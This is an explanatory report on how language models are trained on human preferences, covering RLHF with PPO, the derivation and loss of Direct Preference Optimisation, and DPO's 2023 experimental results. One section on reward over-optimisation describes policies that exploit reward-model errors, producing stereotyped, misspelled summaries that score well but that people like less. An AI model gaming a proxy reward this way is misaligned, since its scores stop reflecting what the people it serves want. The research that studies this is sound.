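# Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) and the training methods that followed it

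## Training language models on human preferences before 2023

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human judgements about which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure OpenAI had used to turn its text predictor GPT-3 into an assistant that follows instructions. Later researchers changed DPO's loss function, ran it on newly generated answers, or returned to reinforcement learning in forms that need less computation. Nearly all of them kept RLHF's vocabulary and much of its mathematics, so this report begins with RLHF.

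### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker. In reinforcement learning, anything that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation is called a policy. A language model is a policy whose situation is a prompt and whose action is a piece of text. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, notes that the action can be either a single token or the whole response, and that implementers use both conventions.

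Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\times\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\times\cdots\times\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

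Here $y_{<T}$ stands for all the tokens before $y_T$. These products get very small. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of one half, the response has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Programs therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, and the same response gets a log-probability of about −139. The ranking of responses stays the same, because the logarithm rises whenever the probability does. Logarithms also make it easy to compare two models, because the log of the ratio between their probabilities for a response is one sum minus another. Every extra token adds a term that is zero or negative, so long responses tend to have low log-probabilities whatever their quality, which matters for several later methods.

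### From demonstrations to a reward model

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied learning from human comparisons to Atari games and simulated robots. It estimated that 5,000 labels took roughly five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. With 5,000 comparisons, they trained a model to continue a passage in a cheerful or physically descriptive style. Summarising went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, their models copied whole sentences from the source, which the labellers liked, perhaps because they were judging by simple rules of thumb.

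*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to build InstructGPT from GPT-3. This method became the template for later work.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the SFT dataset held some 13,000 prompts. Training raises the log-probability of each token in the demonstrations. This improves the model considerably, but Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues observed in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that imitation does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also teaches the model to reproduce bad demonstrations along with good ones.

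The second step uses human rankings because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses gives six preference pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. Each preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen ($y_w$, for "winner") and the other rejected ($y_l$, for "loser"). The labels are noisy, since training labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

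Noisy choices call for a model of choice that allows for noise, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response depends on the scores like this:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

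Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance and a lead of three gives it 95%. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding the same amount to every response to a prompt doesn't change the predictions. The formula makes the strong assumption that all responses fall on a single scale, so it cannot represent circular preferences or two groups of people who want opposite things. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each because of cost, and conceded that the average preference may be the wrong target where people disagree.

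To estimate the rewards, they took a language model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained it on the pairs. The result is a reward model $r_\phi$, and its loss is the negative log-probability of the human choices under Bradley–Terry:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The loss is 0.05 for a pair that the model orders correctly by three points, 0.69 for a tie, and 3.05 for a pair it gets wrong by three points, so the pairs that are badly wrong have the most influence on training. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, because pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. They fixed this by processing all pairs from a prompt together. They also trained reward models on data from four fifths of the labellers.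 These models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time and those of the labellers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, which is close to the rate at which the labellers agree with each other.

### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

In the third step the policy writes responses to about 31,000 prompts that carry no human labels at all, and training adjusts it to score well on the reward model. It must not wander too far in the process, so the objective has two parts:

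$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which this step started. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy concentrates on text that is unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. InstructGPT used β = 0.02, so a response with a log-probability 20 points higher under the policy than under the reference model (nearly 500 million times more probable) had its reward reduced by 0.4. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the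 policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those on which the reward model was trained.

The objective has an exact mathematical solution, which DPO later took as its starting point, but RLHF practitioners searched for it by trial and error. They could not optimise the objective directly with plain gradient descent, because sampling discrete tokens breaks the chain of derivatives between the reward and the model's parameters. They usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) had designed for robots and video games and described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*.

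In each iteration of PPO, the policy generates a batch of responses (512 in InstructGPT). The reward model scores each finished response, and the program subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at every token. Nearly any answer to an easy prompt scores well, so the raw score is of little use by itself. PPO therefore trains another network, the value network, to predict the remaining reward from the prompt and the partial response. (GRPO, a later algorithm, has no value network.) The advantage is how much the actual reward exceeds that prediction. PPO then updates the policy to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable.

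The last part of the loop is a limit on the size of the step. Let $\rho_t$ be the ratio between a token's probability under the policy being updated and its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and let $A_t$ be the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

With ε = 0.2, the value in InstructGPT, if a token starts at a probability of 10%, the objective stops rewarding increases above 12% for a good token and decreases below 8% for a bad one. If an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps the full gradient for correcting it. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Training with clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, while training without any limit scored −0.39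 because the policy ended up far worse than random on one task. The networks were tiny, but a single oversized update is also a danger when training language models.

PPO's clip limits how far the policy can move from its most recent version in each update. Many small updates can still take the policy far from the frozen reference model. The KL penalty discourages this because it increases with the policy's total distance from that model.

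Labellers preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. Labellers who had produced none of the training data ranked the models similarly, though they came from the same agencies. However, reinforcement learning worsened performance on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Raising β did not fix this, but mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates reversed most of the decline, and the published InstructGPT models were trained this way.

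### What the loop cost

A PPO run needs four models at once:

| Model | Job | Changes during the loop? | Size in the largest InstructGPT run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | writes the responses | yes | 175 billion parameters |
| Reference model | supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | no | 175 billion |
| Reward model | scores finished responses | no | 6 billion |
| Value network | predicts the reward still to come | yes | 6 billion |

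The two models being trained need extra memory for gradients and for the optimiser's running averages. The policy also has to generate its responses one token at a time before it can learn from them, which supervised training does not require. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation and the reinforcement learning stage took 60, about twelve times as much. Some of the difference came from the pretraining text they mixed in. For OpenAI, the reinforcement learning stage took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3, which had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For a university group that downloaded a pretrained model and only fine-tuned it, reinforcement learning was most of the computation. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days for the reinforcement learning of a 6.7-billion-parameter summariser.

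Rafailov and colleagues, who were proposing an alternative to RLHF, called it "a complex and often unstable procedure". The workarounds in OpenAI's own papers support that description. Ouyang and colleagues kept the reward model at 6 billion parameters partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable, which made the larger network a poor starting point for the value network. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value network separate parameters because its early updates could otherwise partly destroy the pretrained policy. PPO can also be unstable because, unlike in supervised training, where the data are fixed, each update changes the responses that make up the next batch, so a bad update produces bad data to learn from.

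### When the reward stops meaning anything

A reward model approximates human judgement from a limited sample, and a policy trained against it for long enough will exploit its errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which a higher reward from the reward model means a strictly lower true reward.

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using different KL penalties, and asked people to judge the results. Light training improved the summaries, but with more training human approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the over-optimised policy wrote a summary that kept the gist but opened with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing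 gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with a plea for help. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a password left saved on a work computer also kept the gist, but had much the same style and the same misspelling.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect more systematically. Human labels are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As a policy trained against one of the smaller models, the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve fitted $R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated from the runs. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Larger reward models and more comparisons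 gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of any size learned almost nothing.

Their result on the KL penalty doesn't fit the usual explanation of what it does. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so in their setup β only acted like early stopping. They warned that this could depend heavily on training settings, and the gold model is only a model of human preferences. The rise and fall in gold score does seem to be general, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported the same pattern for methods that have no separate reward model.

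### Offline and online training

Offline training uses a fixed set of responses, while online training uses responses the current policy has just produced. SFT is offline, as is fitting a reward model to a finished set of preference pairs, while PPO is online.

"Online" and "offline" can also describe how people collect labels, which makes some older papers confusing. Ziegler and colleagues gathered human judgements while the policy was training. Stiennon and colleagues instead sent labellers large batches and retrained between them. They called this the offline setting, although their policy still learned online from its own summaries. Similarly, most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from the SFT models, and the reward model then had to score text from a policy that was moving away from them. Researchers can repeat the labelling and retrain the reward model as the policy changes, but this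 requires another round of human work.

Offline training takes less compute and is easier to repeat, because the model doesn't have to generate responses during training and a research group can use preference pairs that others have collected and published. However, those pairs may reflect the mistakes of a different model. If the policy develops a fault that appears in none of the pairs, the data doesn't directly penalise it. In online training, the policy generates the bad response, receives a score for it and can adjust, provided the score is accurate. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to train offline on a fixed set of preference pairs, without sampling from the policy.

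## How DPO removes the separate reward model

RLHF fits a reward model to preference pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to search for the policy with the best balance between reward and KL penalty. DPO needs neither the reward model nor the search. For any reward function, a short formula gives the policy with the best balance. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged that formula to write the reward in terms of the policy, and put the result into the loss that RLHF uses for its reward model. Minimising this loss trains the policy directly.

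### The best policy for a given reward

Take any reward function $r(x,y)$, and leave aside for now where it comes from. RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. That divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, so both terms fit inside one average. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

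$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The right-hand side would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because its values don't add up to 1 over all the possible responses. Dividing them by their sum fixes this:

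$$Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The sum $Z(x)$ is the partition function, a name that comes from statistical physics. For each prompt, the quantity to minimise is now

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big] - \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ depends on the prompt, the reference model, the reward and β, but not on $\pi$, so changing the policy only affects the first term, the KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Its probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

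Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) derived this formula before DPO, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and interpreted it as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior belief about what to write, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence from the reward, and $Z$ is the constant that makes the updated probabilities sum to 1. The formula also shows how the KL penalty makes the best policy spread probability across answers instead of collapsing onto one. Korbak and colleagues pointed out that without the penalty, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

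### An example with three answers

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible answers and that β = 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.360 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.217 | 0.587 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.053 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 3.776 | 1 |

The optimal policy moves probability from A and C to B, but still gives A more than a third of the time. Its average reward is 1.534 and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.205, so its objective is 1.329. The reference model has an average reward of 1.1 and no penalty, so its objective is 1.1. A policy that always answered B would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.204, so its objective would be 0.796, which is lower than the reference model's.

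β decides how far the policy moves. With β = 10, the optimal probabilities are 0.494, 0.327 and 0.179, which are close to the reference model's. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives answer B more than 99.99% of the time.

### Why nobody could use the formula directly

$Z$ has one term for each possible response, so with three possible answers it has three terms. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could write about $10^{940}$ different responses of 200 tokens, and computing $Z$ would require a probability from the reference model and a score from the reward model for every one of them.

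$Z$ is hard to estimate from a sample. It is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, and with β = 0.1, a response that scores one point higher than another counts about 22,000 times as much in this average. A response that turns up once in 10,000 responses can therefore contribute more than all the others together, and a smaller sample will probably miss it. Each prompt also needs its own estimate. Rafailov and colleagues say that estimating $Z$ takes a lot of computation even with a trained reward model, and this makes the formula hard to use.

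Knowing $Z$ for a prompt would not be enough to generate a response from $\pi^*$. A language model chooses one token at a time, and choosing the next token in the proportions of $\pi^*$ would require a similar sum over every possible continuation. RLHF practitioners therefore trained a network to approximate $\pi^*$ with PPO. The partition function has a counterpart in PPO, where Rafailov and colleagues interpret $\beta\log Z(x)$ as a kind of value function for the reference model. Leaving this term out does not change the best policy, but it can make the gradient estimates so noisy that training becomes unstable. PPO's value network can compensate for the missing term, but it is an additional network and can be hard to train.

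### How Z cancels

The way around $Z$ is to solve the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$Z$ is still there, but the term that contains it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and subtracting one from the other removes it:

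$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The three answers show that nothing gets lost. The term $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward:

| Answer | True reward | Implicit reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | log(0.360 / 0.5) = −0.329 | 1.329 |
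| B | 2 | log(0.587 / 0.3) = 0.671 | 1.329 |
| C | 0 | log(0.053 / 0.2) = −1.329 | 1.329 |

Every implicit reward is lower than the true reward by $\log Z$, which is log 3.776, or 1.329. B still leads A by exactly 1 point, and A still leads C by the same amount. The implicit rewards therefore predict that people will choose B over A 73% of the time, just as the true rewards do.

$Z$ cancels only when two responses to the same prompt are compared. If a labeller scored a single response 7 out of 10, there would be no second reward to subtract, and $Z$ would remain.

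### The loss

Nobody knows $\pi^*$ in advance, so DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and adjusts the parameters to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. The trainable policy has an implicit reward of its own,

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big),$$

and the loss is the negative log-probability that these rewards assign to the recorded choices:

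$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the reward model's loss from RLHF, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. It is an ordinary classification loss for predicting which of two responses people chose. Rafailov and colleagues also derived a version for rankings of more than two responses, where $Z$ cancels in the same way. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, another chapter of his textbook, that practitioners use the ranking version far less than the pairwise one.

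Suppose many people compare answers A and B from the example, and 73% choose B. The average loss on this pair is lowest when the policy also predicts 73%, which happens when B's implicit reward leads A's by 1. With enough labels for all three pairs, the implicit rewards end up with the same differences as the true ones. $\pi^*$ is the only policy with these differences, because a policy's probabilities must sum to 1. In this ideal case, DPO and perfectly executed RLHF produce the same model.

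Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also requires the optimal policy to give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, which doesn't always happen. If the reference model gives the rejected response 90% and the chosen one 10%, a one-point reward lead for the chosen response at β = 1 only reduces the odds in favour of the rejected response from 9:1 to about 3.3:1. However, $Z$ still cancels in this case, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF's own optimum favours the rejected response here. Both methods share this weakness, which comes from combining a KL penalty with a poor reference model.

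Other groups were also looking for ways to avoid reinforcement learning around this time. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes three such methods. One of them, SLiC-HF, penalises the model whenever the chosen response's log-probability doesn't exceed the rejected one's by a fixed margin. A second term in its loss trains the model to imitate good responses. Another method, RRHF, trains the model to rank several responses by their log-probability per token, but still needs a reward model to supply the target ranking. DPO's loss looks similar, but Rafailov and colleagues derived it from RLHF's objective, which is why it includes a reference model and β.

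### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss shows how each preference pair changes the model. Write $u$ for the margin, which is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the reference model's probabilities are constants, so

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

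Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The last bracket gives the direction that raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pair counts. It equals the probability, under the policy's implicit rewards, that the rejected response is preferred to the chosen one.

Here are four cases with β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues. The changes are in log-probability, relative to the reference model.

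| Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| +20 | −30 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so every pair has a margin of zero and a weight of one half. In the second row, the chosen response's log-probability has risen by 2 and the rejected one's has fallen by 3. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the pair now has about three quarters of its initial weight. A pair that has moved the wrong way, as in the third row, has more than its initial weight. In the last row, the margin favours the chosen response so strongly that the pair has almost no further effect on training.

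The weight also shows how DPO limits drift without a separate KL term in the loss. With β = 0.1, the two log-probabilities must move 50 points apart before the weight drops to 0.007. With β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, 10 points are enough. A larger β therefore shrinks the updates while the policy is still close to the reference model. Lambert notes that the data and the chosen β fix in advance the distance DPO aims for, whereas reinforcement learning bases each step on newly generated responses.

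The reference model appears in the gradient only through the weight. If the weight were the same for every pair, training would raise the probability of chosen responses and lower that of rejected ones, regardless of how far either had already moved. Rafailov and colleagues tried a method of this kind, called unlikelihood training, on summaries of Reddit posts. The model answered a post about a new relationship with "girl" followed by the word "when" repeated until the end. The researchers attributed this to the lack of any limit on how far training could lower the log-probability of rejected responses.

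### Why the language model is "secretly a reward model"

The DPO paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. The implicit reward is a score for any response to any prompt, computed from only the policy, the reference model and β. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this score can represent any preferences that an ordinary reward model can under the Bradley–Terry model.

Their proof begins by grouping reward functions into equivalence classes. Two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ are equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt:

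$$r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$$

Adding 5 points to all three answers in the example gives an equivalent reward function. Equivalent reward functions predict the same human choices and lead to the same optimal policy. The extra points multiply every term in the table, and therefore $Z$, by $e^5$, so the optimal probabilities remain 0.360, 0.587 and 0.053. Preference data isn't enough to single out one of the equivalent reward functions, but any of them works equally well for training a policy.

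Theorem 1 of the paper states that if the reference model gives every response a probability above zero and β is positive, every equivalence class contains a reward of the form

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

for some policy $\pi$. The proof takes any reward in the class and subtracts $\beta\log Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, so the result is still in the class. By the rearranged formula above, what remains is exactly the implicit reward of the optimal policy. A further proposition shows that each class contains only one reward of this form, because only one member of the class has $Z = 1$. In the example, the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 give $Z = 3.776$, while the implicit rewards of −0.329, 0.671 and −1.329 give $Z = 1$. The condition on the reference model is easy to meet, since a standard language model assigns at least a tiny probability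 to every token.

The theorem concerns which rewards the formula can express, and does not guarantee that a language model trained on a limited number of pairs will score new responses as well as a separate reward model would. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares explicit and implicit reward models, which can use the same data, loss and starting network. The only difference is that an explicit reward model computes its score with a special last layer, while an implicit one computes it from token probabilities.

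*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that implicit reward models consistently did worse than explicit ones, using models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues later traced the gap to the implicit models' reliance on specific words. Training an implicit reward model to score one response higher may not raise the score of a paraphrase, and can even lower it. In experiments with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, implicit reward models did worse than explicit ones on paraphrased or translated responses, but did as well or better when the test moved to mathematics and code.

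Razin and colleagues also showed that a language model can rank answers correctly even when it can't generate them. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs of routes through a network of points, where the chosen route visited every point once and returned to the start. The model's implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, but the model generated no correct routes. The implicit reward measures how much more probable a response has become relative to the reference model, so a response can have a high reward and still be very unlikely. For example, if a response's probability starts at one in a billion and increases a thousandfold, it is still only one in a million.

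### The code, and what it saves

In the programming library PyTorch, the loss takes a few lines:

```python
import torch.nn.functional as F

def dpo_loss(policy_chosen, policy_rejected,
             ref_chosen, ref_rejected, beta=0.1):
    chosen_reward = beta * (policy_chosen - ref_chosen)
    rejected_reward = beta * (policy_rejected - ref_rejected)
    return -F.logsigmoid(chosen_reward - rejected_reward).mean()
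```

Each of the first four inputs holds one model's log-probabilities for a batch of complete responses. The program calculates each log-probability by running the model over the prompt and response and adding up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. The example code in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a library of training methods, does this for both models and turns off gradient calculation for the reference model, which stays frozen. Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of one millionth.

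DPO keeps only two of PPO's four models, the policy and the reference model, and the reference model doesn't have to be in memory during training. Its log-probabilities for a fixed dataset never change, so a program can compute them once at the beginning and store two numbers for each pair of responses. In *Lecture 6* of the course that goes with his textbook, Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory by about 50%. The saving is probably smaller when training updates every parameter of the policy, because the policy then takes up much more memory than the frozen reference model.

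DPO also avoids generating text during training. Generating a 200-token response takes 200 sequential runs of the model, since each token depends on those before it. DPO's dataset already contains the responses, so the model can process all 200 tokens in a single run.

### What the derivation assumes

The argument that DPO reaches the same policy as RLHF depends on three assumptions, and later researchers contested each of them.

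DPO assumes that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. This assumption is the only reason for the loss to depend on the difference between two rewards in this particular way. RLHF makes the same assumption when it trains a reward model. Lambert describes IPO, one of the later loss functions, as a move away from this assumption.

The preference pairs also have to cover the relevant responses, because the loss depends only on responses in the dataset. Suppose the data for the three-answer example contained only comparisons between A and B. The loss would then determine the ratio between their probabilities, but not the probability of C. A policy with probabilities of 0.038 for A, 0.062 for B and 0.9 for C would have the same loss as the optimal one, although it gives the worst answer 90% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues recommended generating the pairs with the reference model.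 If the pairs came from a model that was not available, they first fine-tuned their reference model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) cites two papers from 2024 that argue DPO can fail without strong coverage.

Finally, the policy must be able to express $\pi^*$. The derivation optimises over all probability distributions, as if the model could set the probability of every response to every prompt separately. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are responses, so making one response more likely also affects others. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO recovers the RLHF policy exactly when the model can express the true reward as an implicit reward, but they dispute that real language models usually can.

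## The 2023 results and the first models trained with DPO

DPO is guaranteed to find the same policy as RLHF only under ideal conditions, so Rafailov and colleagues also tested it on real models of up to 6 billion parameters. They compared it with PPO and other methods on film reviews, summaries and dialogue. DPO did at least as well as PPO in these tests, but few open models used it until other researchers found suitable data and settings in the autumn of 2023.

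### Film reviews with a known reward

In the first experiment, GPT-2-large, an older model with under a billion parameters, had to continue film reviews in a positive tone from their first few words. A sentiment classifier's score served as the true reward. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the scores to form six preference pairs per opening, or 150,000 in total.

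Because they knew the true reward, they could measure both parts of RLHF's objective. They did 22 training runs across the methods, varying how far each method let the policy move from the reference model. For DPO, they tried values of β from 0.05 to 5. After every 100 training steps, they recorded the policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. They compared rewards at equal KL, because a method that gets more reward by drifting much further isn't necessarily better.

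DPO had the highest reward at every KL value. It even beat a version of PPO that was given the classifier's scores directly, although DPO was only told which of two continuations had scored higher. DPO and PPO have the same objective, so the result compares how well each method optimises it. The researchers had tuned their own implementation of PPO, but the gap could still depend on that implementation.

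### Summaries, judged by people and by GPT-4

The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. DPO and PPO were both trained using human preferences that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, starting from the same SFT version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones written by people. DPO's summaries won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO's won 57%.

Both results are for a sampling temperature of 0, at which the model always chooses the most probable next token. Higher temperatures make the choice more random. As the temperature rose, PPO's summaries got much worse and could become no better than those of the original GPT-J, while DPO's declined less. DPO's best win rate was also higher than that of best-of-N sampling, which generates many summaries and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest.

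Rafailov and colleagues then checked GPT-4's judgements against those of human volunteers. They compared three sets of summaries with PPO's summaries at temperature 0, its best setting. The table shows how often each set beat PPO:

| Summaries | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, prompt asking for concision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| SFT, temperature 0.25 | 27% | 32% | 43% |
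| PPO, temperature 1 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. With 272 respondents, the margin of error is about six points, so DPO's lead is probably real but may be small. GPT-4 favoured PPO when asked only which summary covered the important points better, and DPO when also asked to consider concision. The researchers used the second prompt for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to those from people. However, switching prompts changed DPO's win rate by seven points, more than the four-point gap between DPO and PPO in the main comparison.

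People agreed with each other 65% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them about as often on the DPO summaries. This PPO model does not seem to have been a very strong baseline, since the table shows that people chose the SFT model's summaries over PPO's 43% of the time.

The researchers also used the models trained on Reddit posts to summarise news articles, which neither method had trained on. At temperature 0, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%. DPO kept its lead even though PPO had the advantage of extra Reddit posts without human labels.

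### Dialogue without a good PPO baseline

For dialogue, the researchers used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Each ends with two replies and a label showing which one a person preferred. No standard SFT model existed for this dataset, so they first trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, to imitate the preferred replies, and then applied DPO. In evaluations using GPT-4 as the judge, DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies improved on the preferred ones in the test set.

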